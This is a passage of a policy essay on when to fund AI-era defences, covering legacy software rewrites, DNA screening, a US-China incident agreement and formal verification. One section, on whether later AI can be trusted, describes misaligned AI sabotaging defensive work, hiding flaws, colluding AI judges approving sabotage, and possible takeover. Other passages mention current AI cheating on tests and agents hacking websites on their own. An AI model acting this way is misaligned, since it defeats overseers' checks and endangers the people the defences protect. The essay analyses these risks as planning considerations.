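Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever date they like on the grounds that the experts cannot rule it out. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which he thinks is very unlikely to happen until the events have begun. If he is right, a funder probably won't learn the threat date from a $10 million first stage, but may learn a lot about the defence.

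Slow projects can still be worthwhile when transformative AI could arrive at any of a wide range of dates. Ord puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

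His estimate of a one-in-five chance over five years can also serve as a hazard rate of about 0.37% a month. For the $100 million defence whose cost falls by 10% a month, starting now is then better than waiting if an attack would do more than about $2.7 billion of damage. This is only an illustration, since attackers may be able to break into hospital scanners long before AI transforms the world.

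Ord advises society at large to hedge more against early dates, when people will be least prepared. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction and neglected projects that need five years or more. A funder should therefore look at what others are doing before deciding how to split its money. It should also be wary of defences that take years to build and depend on the details of today's world, since by 2035 different companies may lead the field and hospitals may use different machines.

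### The guesses that reverse the answer

The charity can get a quote for what a defence costs now. It can also use past prices to estimate how fast that cost is falling, though they are an imperfect guide. The chance of an attack and the damage it would do are mostly guesses, and experts disagree about them far more than about prices.

Forecasts for engineered pandemics, for example, differ widely. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used a tournament in which 170 people debated and forecast risks to humanity. Half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. From their answers, Clancy calculated that the specialists expected about 20 times as many deaths a year from new biological dangers as the superforecasters did, and put the yearly risk of extinction about 140 times higher. He found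 that whether faster science is good for humanity may depend on which group is right.

The same disagreement can decide when to start a defence. The specialists' median forecast was an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, up from 1.22% by 2030. The superforecasters' medians were 1.5% by 2050 and 0.25% by 2030. If the increase is spread evenly over the 20 years between those dates, the monthly risk is about 0.028% for the specialists and 0.005% for the superforecasters. Suppose that 80 million people would die, that each life is worth $1 million (far less than many governments assume), and that the $100 million defence would prevent only a thousandth of the deaths. A month's delay then costs about $23 million by the specialists' forecasts and $4 million by the superforecasters'. If waiting saves $10 million a month, the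 specialists would start now and the superforecasters would wait almost nine months.

Such a reversal can happen whenever the decision is fairly close. The table shows how much each input in the original example would have to change, on its own, to reverse the answer.

| Input | Original value | Start now instead of waiting ($500 million damage) | Wait instead of starting now ($10 billion damage) |
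|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | As in the column heading | Above $1 billion | Below $1 billion |
| Hazard rate | 1% a month | Above 2% | Below 0.1% |
| Fall in cost | 10% a month | Below 5% | Above 100% |
| Cost today | $100 million | Below $50 million | Above $1 billion |

With $500 million at stake, an error of a factor of two in any input is enough to remove the reason to wait. The assumed fall in cost may itself be too fast. For a defence with 40% human work, the earlier estimates imply that cost falls by about 4% to 7% a month over the first year, which would shorten the best wait from seven months to between zero and about four. With $10 billion at stake, a planner's estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for waiting to make sense.

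The inputs may also change together, because faster AI progress lowers costs and brings the threat closer. Suppose that in a fast world the cost falls by 15% a month and the hazard rate is 4%, while in a slow world the figures are 5% and 0.5%. With $500 million at stake, the team should start now in the fast world and wait 14 months in the slow one. If AI labour is getting cheaper faster than expected, a planner should therefore check whether the threat has also moved closer before deciding to wait longer.

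The charity can decide without an exact hazard rate by working out how high the rate would have to be to justify starting now. Suppose the new image reader would cost $200,000 today, including human review, and that this cost falls by 5% a month. Waiting a month then saves $10,000. If an attack through the old code would cost hospitals $20 million, a hazard rate above 0.05% a month, or about 0.6% a year, justifies starting now. If the charity could use its money to prevent five times as much harm elsewhere, the threshold would be about 3% a year.

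## Which defensive work can be left to later AI

The charity could work out a price and a break-even risk for its image reader, but for many defences nobody has figures even that good. Several authors have proposed rougher tests that sort work by type. Three very different jobs show how useful these tests are.

Repairing old software is the charity's problem on a larger scale. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, proposes spending $100 million to rewrite 100 million lines of widely used C and C++ code in Rust before 2030. Rust's compiler rejects most of the memory mistakes that C allows. The Institute expects the project to save about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws. If AI helped them exploit 2%, the savings would exceed $7 billion, with the other assumptions unchanged.

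DNA screening software compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and refers close matches to a person. Forethought lists this screening among the promising uses of AI because it could prevent somebody from making a new pandemic virus.

The remaining job is an agreement between states on AI incidents. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. Stephen Wu, a fund manager quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was still unclear whether the text would define an incident (a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in, a market crash) and who would staff the channel on each side.

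### How well early work keeps

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay, Toby Ord gave one reason to leave work until later and four to do it early. The reason to wait is nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one danger may find that another was worse, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway. She could not have known this in advance, but would have wasted less effort by starting later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

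He was thinking of AI risks that experts then placed 25 to 35 years ahead. A tenfold loss over 30 years, at a constant rate, is about 7% a year, so work on a threat two years away loses only about 14% of its value. AI changes faster than most fields, so the real loss is probably larger. Even so, nearsightedness is a poor reason to postpone repairs to code that attackers can search for flaws today.

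It matters more for DNA screening, because a list of today's dangerous sequences will be less useful if AI helps people design toxins that resemble nothing on it. Similarly, if diplomats had drafted an incident agreement in 2024, they would probably have left out AI agents that hack into websites by themselves, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

Ord's reasons for early work apply mostly to work that makes later work better. One of them, which he calls course setting, is that a change of direction is worth more the earlier it comes, because people spend less time going the wrong way. For old software, this means choosing the right libraries (code that many programs share) to translate, since stronger AI will otherwise only rewrite the wrong ones faster. The Institute for Progress wants to rank libraries by popularity, state of maintenance, importance for security and difficulty of translation.

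Self-improvement means a lasting gain in skill or organisation that takes little effort to keep up. Many maintainers of C libraries know little Rust, and if they learn it now, they can use it in every later translation. Learning it now is worthwhile only if people will still have to read the code in a few years.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement growing too fast may lose its values or collapse. A DNA screening project grows by signing up companies, and each one matters because a customer refused by one company can try another.

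Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning that its stages have to be done in order. Builders finish one floor of a skyscraper before they start the next. Governments have to agree on what an incident is before they can decide who should take the call, and only then can those people practise. Ord was least certain about this reason, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a hundred AI systems can look for an insight in parallel, but if the solution takes three or four insights that build on each other, they have to find them in order.

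Ord guessed that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. If both his guesses use the same baseline, an early hour of recruiting is worth about a hundred times as much as an early hour of specific research. He allowed for exceptions. Some early research is necessary to find out whether a danger is real, and a movement that never does any would have trouble raising money. Twelve years after the Global Priorities Project first published the essay, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum returned to it. One thought that other work had repeatedly taken people and money from the projects best at attracting more of both.

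### When help would come too late

Ord compares the value of early and late work, but late work sometimes has no value. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list conditions under which people should not leave a problem to superintelligence. Their example of work that can wait is a manual search for new drugs, because if AI soon transforms drug discovery, its results will far exceed the early ones. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which will probably come late, although they would like a few people to become experts in it.

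One condition for building a defence now is that the problem arrives before AI that can deal with it. Their most worrying example is a group that uses moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. The same group would then control stronger AI, so people who had waited for its help could not simply use it to restore the balance of power. Fixing old software clearly meets this condition, and DNA screening probably does too, since attackers could use new AI before repairs or vaccines were ready. The incident agreement already meets it, given what OpenAI's agents have done.

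In other cases, the chance to solve a problem comes well before the problem itself. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these precedents could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and point out that the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If work on such rules waits until superintelligence can help, it may have to fit within rules that others have already made. The first definition of an AI incident could be similarly long-lasting. The US and Chinese governments have not yet agreed even on what to call the subject. The White House calls it "super intelligence" and maintains that both leaders agreed to do so, while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it AI.

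Other opportunities close because of time lags. Negotiating a treaty or setting up an institution can take years, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make either much faster. The people in charge also need time to learn enough to judge the advice they get. Most political terms last for years, so early choices of leaders are hard to undo. These lags count towards the time it takes to deploy a defence.

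Talks between the United States and China illustrate the pace of diplomacy. In September, the White House announced that the next meeting would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Trump and Xi met in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Two months of diplomacy had produced a spoken understanding, and it was not about the incident channel.

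A subtler reason to act early is that countries don't yet know which of them will lead in superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the philosopher John Rawls's idea of the veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. Suppose a country values power at the square root of its share, so that each additional share is worth less than the one before. A guaranteed 20% of all power is then worth about 0.45, on a scale where total control is worth 1, while a 20% chance of total control is worth only 0.2. Such countries would all gain by agreeing to share power, but they have to agree before one of them wins, because the winner would have no reason to sign.

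The same reasoning applies to AI incidents. Neither government now knows whose agents will cause the next serious one, so both might accept a duty to report it. After an incident, the government responsible would prefer a definition of reportable incidents that excludes it. However, this uncertainty isn't always necessary for talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him freer to hold talks, though Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

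MacAskill and Moorhouse's last condition for leaving work to later AI is that the right people will be able and willing to use it. When they wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the most powerful public models. Officials may also distrust AI advice, or follow only the parts they like. People can work on these obstacles now by changing procurement rules and building secure systems. A DNA company, for example, holds its customers' confidential designs, so it can't hand its screening to stronger AI without a system that keeps those designs secret. People can also influence whether AI advisers flatter their users, and whether many people or only a few company heads have access to the best advisers.

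Nearly every defence has some time lag and so meets at least one of these conditions, which is their main weakness as a way of sorting work. A funder also can't use them to decide how much of the work to do early. MacAskill and Moorhouse have superintelligence in mind, while the charity would be waiting for next year's model. The charity needs to know whether harm will come, or an opportunity will close, before AI can do that particular job.

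### What later AI will be worst at

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra advises doing the work that AI will be least able to speed up, which offers a way to choose among the defensive work that could start now. The priority is work where AI will be at a comparative disadvantage in the critical period. AI may have such a disadvantage even if it is better than people at everything by then. *What will remain for people to do* uses the same distinction between absolute and comparative advantage to argue that some paid work could survive even if AI outperforms people at all of it. Its reasoning about jobs also applies to defensive work.

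Suppose AI in the critical period writes code 100 times as fast as a person but builds agreement among officials only twice as fast. An hour that a person spends writing code today would save the later AI 36 seconds of work, while an hour spent building agreement among officials would save it half an hour.

Besides stockpiles and other physical infrastructure, Cotra's main example is social consensus. She mentions the idea of a treaty under which the United States and China would slow AI progress and use much of their AI labour to solve shared problems. An idea like that takes years to become familiar enough for leaders to consider it in a crisis. AI could then work out the details, but she expects people from both countries would still have to meet, reach a decision and feel comfortable with it.

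She thinks AI will generally be best at work where success is visible soon after the attempt. A developer can train a model to write code by checking whether the code runs. Training a model to write plans that people like is also fairly easy, because somebody can read and approve a plan in an afternoon. Training a model to run a year-long project with thousands of people is much harder.

By this test, people should leave most of the translation from C to Rust to later AI, and spend their own time persuading maintainers and hospitals to use the result. Later AI will probably be good at comparing DNA sequences, but not at convincing a small company to turn away paying customers. People would have to do almost all the work on the incident agreement. Even if AI became an excellent negotiator, governments might refuse to let it decide, and Bessent has said he wants human judgement "firmly in command".

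The test depends on a forecast of AI's weaknesses, and forecasters have trouble seeing far ahead there too. Cotra herself suggests that people could use AI research in the critical period to make AI better at the things it does badly. Comparative advantage also matters less if AI labour is plentiful, because there will be enough even for the jobs it does slowly. In that case, it is better to start with whatever takes the most calendar time. That still favours early work on consensus, but it may also favour early work on a long sequence of technical steps, even if AI does them well.

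### Whether early work will be wasted

The market, cheaper AI or new technology could still overtake work that passes all these tests. These are the three dangers in Forethought's appendix, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend choosing work that each threatens least.

The advice to favour tools with few paying customers only partly fits old software, because companies have their own reasons to build good tools for translating their code. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a Microsoft job advertisement whose writer wants to remove all C and C++ from the company by 2030, at a rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". At that rate, one engineer could translate the 100 million lines in the Institute for Progress' plan in a little over eight years, while the Institute wants a staff of tens for up to five years. The rate is still only a goal, so it is too early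 to plan around it.

Companies have less reason to rewrite the free libraries that thousands of them use and a few volunteers maintain. A company that did so would bear the cost, and its competitors would share the benefit. So the charity may well get a translator from the market, but probably no company will pay to check the new image reader and get hospitals to adopt it. DNA screening has a similar problem, because it costs the seller money and doesn't benefit most customers. There is no market for an agreement between governments, although companies could lobby for or against one.

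Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend work that AI will automate slowly, such as work that needs people's involvement or experiments that run at the speed of biology, so that later AI can't easily repeat it. A researcher's review of five of his own papers from 2024, *You should delay engineering heavy research*, gives some idea of how much early work later AI makes easy. He concluded that half of them were mistimed, although he clearly criticises the timing of only two. One described a contest in attacking and defending AI models that were soon out of date. The other took a lot of engineering to produce 56 pages when 15 might have been enough.

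He now assumes that coding time halves every year. He recommends writing down, before starting any large technical project, why it has to happen this year rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time. Good reasons include finding a security flaw before attackers do, removing an obstacle for other researchers, and learning a skill that will last. His work is AI safety research, so a defender can learn from it about the engineering but not about how soon an attack may come. One reader of the post worried that people who plan a late sprint may miss the best moment without noticing.

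The tools for translating old software have already changed once. *Automatically Translating C to Rust* finds that automatic translators are helpful but produce unsafe code that doesn't follow Rust's conventions. Newer tools use language models, and people who spent years refining the older methods may find that much of their work no longer matters. The same could happen to elaborate scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. The Institute for Progress advises against spending heavily on complex scaffolding for translation, since better models will probably solve some of the problems without it. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a translator, built for a US defence research programme, that the company kept simple because safe, correct code is easier to improve later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt likewise prefer good datasets to scaffolding for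 a particular model, and short-term projects to long ones.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's reply that even a short lead can matter is weaker when the threat may be far off. Suppose a screening tool would reach DNA companies in month 18 without help, and extra funding brings this forward to month 12. The funding determines whether the tool is ready in time only if the threat arrives in those six months. The chance of that is 25% if the threat is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next two years, and 10% if the period is five years. If the threat arrives before month 12, the funding still shortens the exposure by six months. But for distant threats, the reply works much better for projects whose lead lasts or grows.

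### Whether people could trust later AI with the job

Leaving work to later AI also assumes that it will do the work honestly. Cotra argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that this assumption is a problem for every kind of defence. If the AI available in the critical period were misaligned and wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon, it would have the same reason to do bad work on biodefence as on alignment research. It would also have a reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly, because people using them might realise that it was misaligned.

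Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought work outside alignment was easier to leave to AI. Someone who believes that alignment is very hard and far from solved has little reason to ask an AI for the solution, because they would suspect sabotage in whatever it proposed. But if they think alignment is one of the easier problems, they can expect to have a brilliant and trustworthy AI, and the obvious move is to use it for all the others.

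Cotra agreed that everything becomes easier if people don't have to worry about alignment, but she pointed out that the usual plan for using AI in defence starts from uncertainty about whether it is aligned. Wiblin's argument therefore works for people who already have good reason to trust the AI, and a funder planning now can't count on being one of them. Cotra is more convincing about the AI's motives, but the three jobs differ in how easily people could catch bad work, which gives Wiblin's view some support in particular cases.

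Rust's compiler checks for memory mistakes regardless of who wrote the code or why. A dishonest AI could still hide a flaw in the program's logic or in sections it marks as exempt from the checks, though reviewers could find the exempt sections by their markings. The Institute for Progress admits that existing tests may not prove that a translated program behaves like the original. It hopes AI can help, because models tend to be better at judging work than at producing it. That hope is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an AI judge with the same hidden aims as the AI that wrote the code might approve the sabotage.

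DNA screening is more vulnerable. An AI could leave a single family of sequences off the screening list, and testers can't check every possible family to find the missing one. Both governments can read every clause of an incident agreement because it is short, but they might not notice what a cleverly worded definition excludes.

Cotra warns that checking everything the AI does would slow the work down, while trusting it without checks could give it the power to take over. She is fairly optimistic that control techniques can get useful work from an AI that people don't trust, as long as it isn't vastly more intelligent than they are. If those techniques fail, people will have to build the remaining defences themselves, and any they finished earlier will be much more valuable.

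Even a small risk of sabotage can outweigh the savings from waiting. Take the defence from the last section, which costs $100 million now or $45 million in two years, with $1 billion of damage at stake. Suppose the threat is certain to arrive, but only after the later version is ready. The funder should build now if there is more than a 5.5% chance that later AI would make the defence useless without anyone noticing. This assumes that current AI can be relied on to do the work properly. But current AI also cheats on tests and might spoil the work too, so the risk from later AI would have to be more than 5.5 percentage points higher to justify building now. It could instead be lower if alignment research goes well in the meantime.

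### Where the tests disagree

The table shows what each test recommends for the three jobs.

| Test | Old software | DNA screening | Incident agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Little reason to wait | Wait to list new threats | Wait to define incidents |
| Course setting | Choose libraries now | Choose what to screen for now | Choose its scope now |
| Self-improvement | Train maintainers now | Train reviewers now | Train officials now |
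| Growth | Recruit maintainers now | Recruit companies now | Bring in other states now |
| Serial depth | Start the longest chains of work now | Little effect | Start now |
| Threat arrives early | Start now | Start now | Start now |
| Precedents | Little effect | Set standards now | Set terms now |
| Time lags | Arrange installation now | Arrange adoption now | Start now |
| Veil of ignorance | No effect | Little effect | Agree duties now |
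| Access to AI help | Arrange access for maintainers now | Arrange secure access now | Arrange access for officials now |
| Comparative disadvantage | Leave most coding | Leave most coding | Start now |
| Markets | Leave translation tools | Start now | Start now |
| Cheap repetition | Leave most coding | Leave most coding | Start now |
| Changing technology | Avoid complex scaffolding | Keep the design simple | Little effect |
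| Trust in later AI | Some reason to start now | Strong reason to start now | Some reason to start now |

Old software may be dangerous this year but ten times cheaper to rewrite next year. Funders can limit the risk of waiting by starting with the code that attackers are most likely to reach. The Institute for Progress suggests libraries that read files or handle network traffic, which have had some of the worst flaws. If an attack on a library would do little damage, its rewrite can wait, even if the library has many flaws.

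The disagreement over DNA screening is harder to resolve. Later AI will probably be very good at recognising dangerous sequences, but people would have trouble noticing if it sabotaged the screening. One compromise is to build a simple screen now that people can inspect, and let later AI add sequences to its list but never remove any. A dishonest AI could still leave out new threats, or add so many harmless sequences that reviewers stopped paying attention, but it couldn't quietly remove existing protection.

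The first text of the incident agreement may last for decades. If diplomats wait, others may set the terms, but if they write a detailed definition of an incident now, they may be stuck with a bad one. They could settle now who answers the call and how quickly, and review the list of incidents every year. They should also agree on the duty to report now, because by a later meeting one government may have an incident it would rather not mention.

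## Preparing data, specifications and workflows for stronger AI

A defender can wait for stronger AI to build a defence and meanwhile do the work that would otherwise delay that AI, such as collecting data, agreeing on what the defence must do and getting permission to use AI on it.

Suppose stronger AI arrives in month 12 and can build a certain defence in one month, but only after six months of preparation. A team that starts preparing when the AI arrives has a working defence in month 19. A team that has already prepared has one in month 13. More generally, if the AI arrives in month *A*, preparation begins in month *s* and takes *P* months, and building takes *B* months, the defence is ready in month

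max(*A*, *s* + *P*) + *B*,

where max means the later of the two dates.

The team gains the full six months as long as it starts preparing by month 6. Each month of delay after that reduces the gain by a month. Starting earlier makes no difference if the AI arrives on schedule, but it helps if the AI arrives early. If the AI arrives in month 8, a team that began preparing today will have its defence in month 9, while one that planned to begin in month 6 will have it in month 13.

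Waiting saves less money on preparation than on building, because people do much of the preparation and their pay isn't falling. The main risk is that the work goes to waste. In the earlier example with a 1% monthly chance of a $500 million attack, the team did best to put off building for a while. But having the defence six months sooner would prevent about $30 million of expected damage. If preparation costs $6 million, doing it early is worthwhile as long as it has more than about a one-in-six chance of proving useful. (The team would have to pay for useful preparation sooner or later, so only useless preparation counts as a loss.)

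### Data

Some data can be collected only now. Public health officials who want to spot a new pathogen in sewage need to know what it normally contains. An AI that arrives in two years could analyse this year's samples far better than anyone can today, but only if somebody collects and keeps them. Similarly, some of the volunteers who wrote the charity's image reader in the 1990s still remember why the code accepts certain damaged files, but in a few years nobody may be able to ask them.

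Examples of good expert work are also worth saving. Forethought suggests collecting the working notes and conversations behind a piece of research, and records of mistakes. Experts usually throw this material away, although an AI could learn more from it than from the finished product alone. For example, a repaired file shows what a maintainer changed, but not which other repairs she considered or why she rejected them.

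Some expert work of this kind is already public in cryptography. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces the release of code for two standard algorithms, with exact statements of what the code must do and proofs that it does so. One, ML-KEM, is a standard for the quantum-safe encryption that Valsorda wants engineers to adopt. Other teams can copy these examples, and AI developers can train models on them.

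Training on such examples can make a large difference. In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) built an automated pipeline that started from existing solutions to programming puzzles and produced about 2,700 programs with proofs. Training on them raised a model's score on DafnyBench, a benchmark of program proofs, from 32.4% to 56.9%. Because the pipeline was automated, the result is also evidence that people may not need to write all of the data.

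Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer datasets to model-specific scaffolding, but not as a strict rule. Forethought argues that scaffolding can be worth building even if the next model makes it obsolete, as long as it helps during a critical period or helps produce good data faster. The charity might reasonably spend a week on scaffolding that helps it record the volunteers' memories, but not six months on scaffolding for the rewrite.

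### Tests

AI developers can improve a model much faster on tasks that a computer can grade. Forethought gives the example of AlphaGo, which could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who wins. Defensive work rarely has such clear rules, so somebody has to design a benchmark or a grader. A published benchmark also gives developers a target to compete for, even if the defender can't pay them.

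Designing a good test is difficult, as one test of AI's ability to write specifications shows. A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts write a correct specification for each of 164 simple programming tasks, which took several person-weeks. They then asked six AI models to write their own. To mark a model's specification, they collected an average of 756 right answers per task and made ten wrong ones by altering a correct program. The specification passed if an AI could prove that it accepted every right answer and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one.

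The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28% on this test of writing specifications, but most of the experts' specifications failed too. Even the model that was best at proving could confirm that a specification accepted all the right answers for only 50 of the experts' 164 specifications. The low scores therefore come partly from the models' weakness at proof. The models also date from late 2025 or earlier. A defender who relied on this test might keep waiting long after AI was ready to write specifications.

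The charity can test its rewrite cheaply against the old version, but it still has to collect the files and decide which differences count as improvements. It should also consider what to publish, because a test that rewards an AI for finding flaws in image readers would help attackers as much as defenders, while one that rewards it for reading difficult files correctly would help attackers very little.

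### Specifications

Running the old and new readers on millions of files doesn't test them on files that attackers have yet to invent. In formal verification, people write a specification in a mathematical language and prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

Proving that software is correct has taken far too much work for most software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core that controls everything else on the machine). Its 8,700 lines of C have about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 for each line of code. When the developers added one new feature, redoing the proofs took about a person-year. At the same ratio, the 100 million lines that the Institute for Progress wants to rewrite would need almost two billion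 lines of proof.

AI is now making proofs much easier to produce. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had moved from formal verification to testing because verification was so hard to apply to large systems. He thinks the leading models of late 2025 marked a step change. With AI, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof language he had never used. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker will reject a bad proof whether the cause is a mistake or sabotage.

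Galois' *High Voltage* describes a harder trial on software already in use. Galois, a verification company, and its partner Math, Inc. are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the part of Linux that sets up many private network connections. They hope to finish in days or weeks, rather than the person-years it would otherwise take. If they fail, they plan to publish exactly where the tools fell short, which would help defenders decide how long to wait.

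When proofs are easy to produce, good specifications become the scarce resource, because a proof checker can't check whether a specification describes what people want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can settle this. It gives the example of a program that should list the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification that required every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

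The charity could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its specification requires only that the image reader never access memory outside its own. A program that refuses to open any image meets that requirement, so the charity would have a mathematical proof of safety for software that hospitals couldn't use to view scans.

Professionals also get specifications wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (February 2026) reported two mistakes in a specification of ML-KEM. One was a wrong rounding constant, so decompressing zero gave a nonzero result when it should have given zero. The code itself used the right formula. Nobody had noticed the mismatch because the library's build software accepted the relevant proofs by default without checking them, while the documentation listed some of that work as complete.

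This version comes from one side of a bitter dispute, in which CE Labs had blocked Symbolic Software's account and closed its earlier proposed fixes. The case also differs slightly from Lahiri's example. The code was right, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the wrong specification. It is more dangerous when an AI misunderstands the task and writes both the specification and the code from that misunderstanding, because then the proof succeeds.

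A proof also covers only the part of a system that the specification describes. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that a verified core still has to work with unverified parts. For example, a flaw in a scanner's login page can leave a hospital exposed even if its image reader is perfect.

### How people can get specifications right

Models so far have done badly in other tests of specification writing too. AI4FM, a research project on AI and formal methods, tried 30 models on 205 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave. The best model was right 8.6% of the time, and larger models were not reliably better. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found only modest success on 303 functions in C, the language of the charity's old code. The models mostly got the functions' behaviour right but made mistakes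 in describing their memory use. These results probably won't hold for long, given how quickly AI has improved at proofs.

AI is already useful if a person makes the decisions. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that writes several candidate programs, looks for an input that gives different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method would suit the charity well. A maintainer who can't read mathematical notation can still say which version is right when one opens a damaged scan and another rejects it.

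Lahiri also describes 3DGen, a system that does something very close to the charity's task. It uses AI to turn the published description of a data format into a formal specification, which another tool converts into a safe reader in C or Rust. 3DGen has produced readers for 20 standard network formats. An image format is similar, so the charity may need to specify only the format and its exceptions, and could then get much of the code automatically.

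### ARIA and Atlas Computing

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, had set aside £18 million in its Safeguarded AI programme to train specialised AI systems for formal verification. ARIA cancelled this part of the programme shortly before applications closed, because programme director David Dalrymple thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive by default. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected.

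ARIA funded open-source tools that AI systems and people can use to write, store and check specifications and proofs. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on these tools and the examples that come with them, because a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests. If he is right, ARIA will get better AI for its purpose without paying for the training.

Nora Ammann, who has since become programme director, sets out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show people the unusual cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. It also supports research on how the people affected by a system can agree on acceptable risks. For example, an AI might prove that a controller will keep the chance of a blackout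 below one in a thousand a year, but somebody still has to decide whether that is low enough.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann's thesis mostly sets out aims, so it is too early to judge the results. Her best evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an earlier American defence programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA is also funding Donaldson's new project, Keystone, which will try to verify the software that runs AI models for their users. He chose this software partly because its specification is unusually clear. The next piece of text a model produces is a well-defined mathematical function of the text before it, and most defences don't start with such an exact specification.

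ARIA could repeat its earlier mistake with the software tools it is now funding. Later AI overtook its plan to train specialised models, and may also write better tools cheaply. Ammann is trying to avoid this by designing the tools for AI agents rather than people. The research on how to agree on risks seems the safer investment, because people will still need to agree even when AI is better.

Atlas Computing, a much smaller American organisation, has worked directly on the specification problem. Its founder reported a grant to build prototype tools for writing and validating specifications (Miyazono, 2025, *Atlas Computing updates*). The first task was to turn plain-language descriptions of cryptography into formal ones. In a later update, Atlas announced that it would split the work with the Beneficial AI Foundation, with Atlas checking that a specification was correct and the foundation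 checking that the code met it.

By February 2026 Atlas had changed its strategy to setting up new organisations for neglected problems in preparing society for AI (Miyazono, 2026). That may well be a better use of its time. But a specification tool needs someone to maintain it until stronger AI arrives, and a funder should ask who that will be before paying for one. A prototype alone doesn't bring any defence closer, so the funder should also ask for evidence that people using the tool make fewer mistakes.

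### Workflows and permissions

Even strong AI may help little if an organisation isn't ready to use what it produces. Google Open Source's *This Week in Open Source for November 20, 2026* (2026) describes automated tools flooding free software projects with reports of flaws and proposed fixes. Maintainers can't review them fast enough, agree on when to make each flaw public, or find money for the work. In that situation, an AI that is better at finding flaws may only add to the backlog of unreviewed reports.

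Standard inputs are one remedy. Forethought advises organisations to use common templates and clear documentation, and to automate frequent, self-contained tasks. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* (2026) describes a practical attempt by Team Atlanta, which won an American government contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The team released a common framework for running such systems on free software, working with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation. A project that connects to the framework once should be able to use a better system later without much new work. The announcement is publicity for the team, so the number of flaws maintainers repair with the framework will be a better measure of its success.

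Legal access to test data takes longer to arrange than templates. The charity's best test files are real patient scans, so hospitals would need a lawful way to share them or to run the tests themselves. Their lawyers may take months to approve this, and stronger AI won't speed them up. Each hospital also needs someone with the authority to approve an update. Otherwise, the IT department, the clinicians and the manufacturer will pass the first request back and forth. An approved budget for AI labour would also let the charity start on the day a suitable model comes out instead of after the next board meeting.

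Ammann makes the related point that a proof's value depends on how many people are willing to act on it. A scanner manufacturer may insist on a year of manual testing even if a machine has checked a proof that the new reader is safe. The charity could ask manufacturers and medical regulators now what they would need to see before accepting a proof in place of some of those tests. If they agreed to accept one, the charity would save deployment time.

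DARPA, the US defence research agency, is working with each branch of the military to get its software teams to adopt formal methods, according to MeriTalk. Formal methods are decades old, and DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that they could protect real machines. DARPA still needs a separate programme to get the military to use them, which suggests that adoption can take years even after a successful demonstration.

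### Whether stronger AI will do the preparation itself

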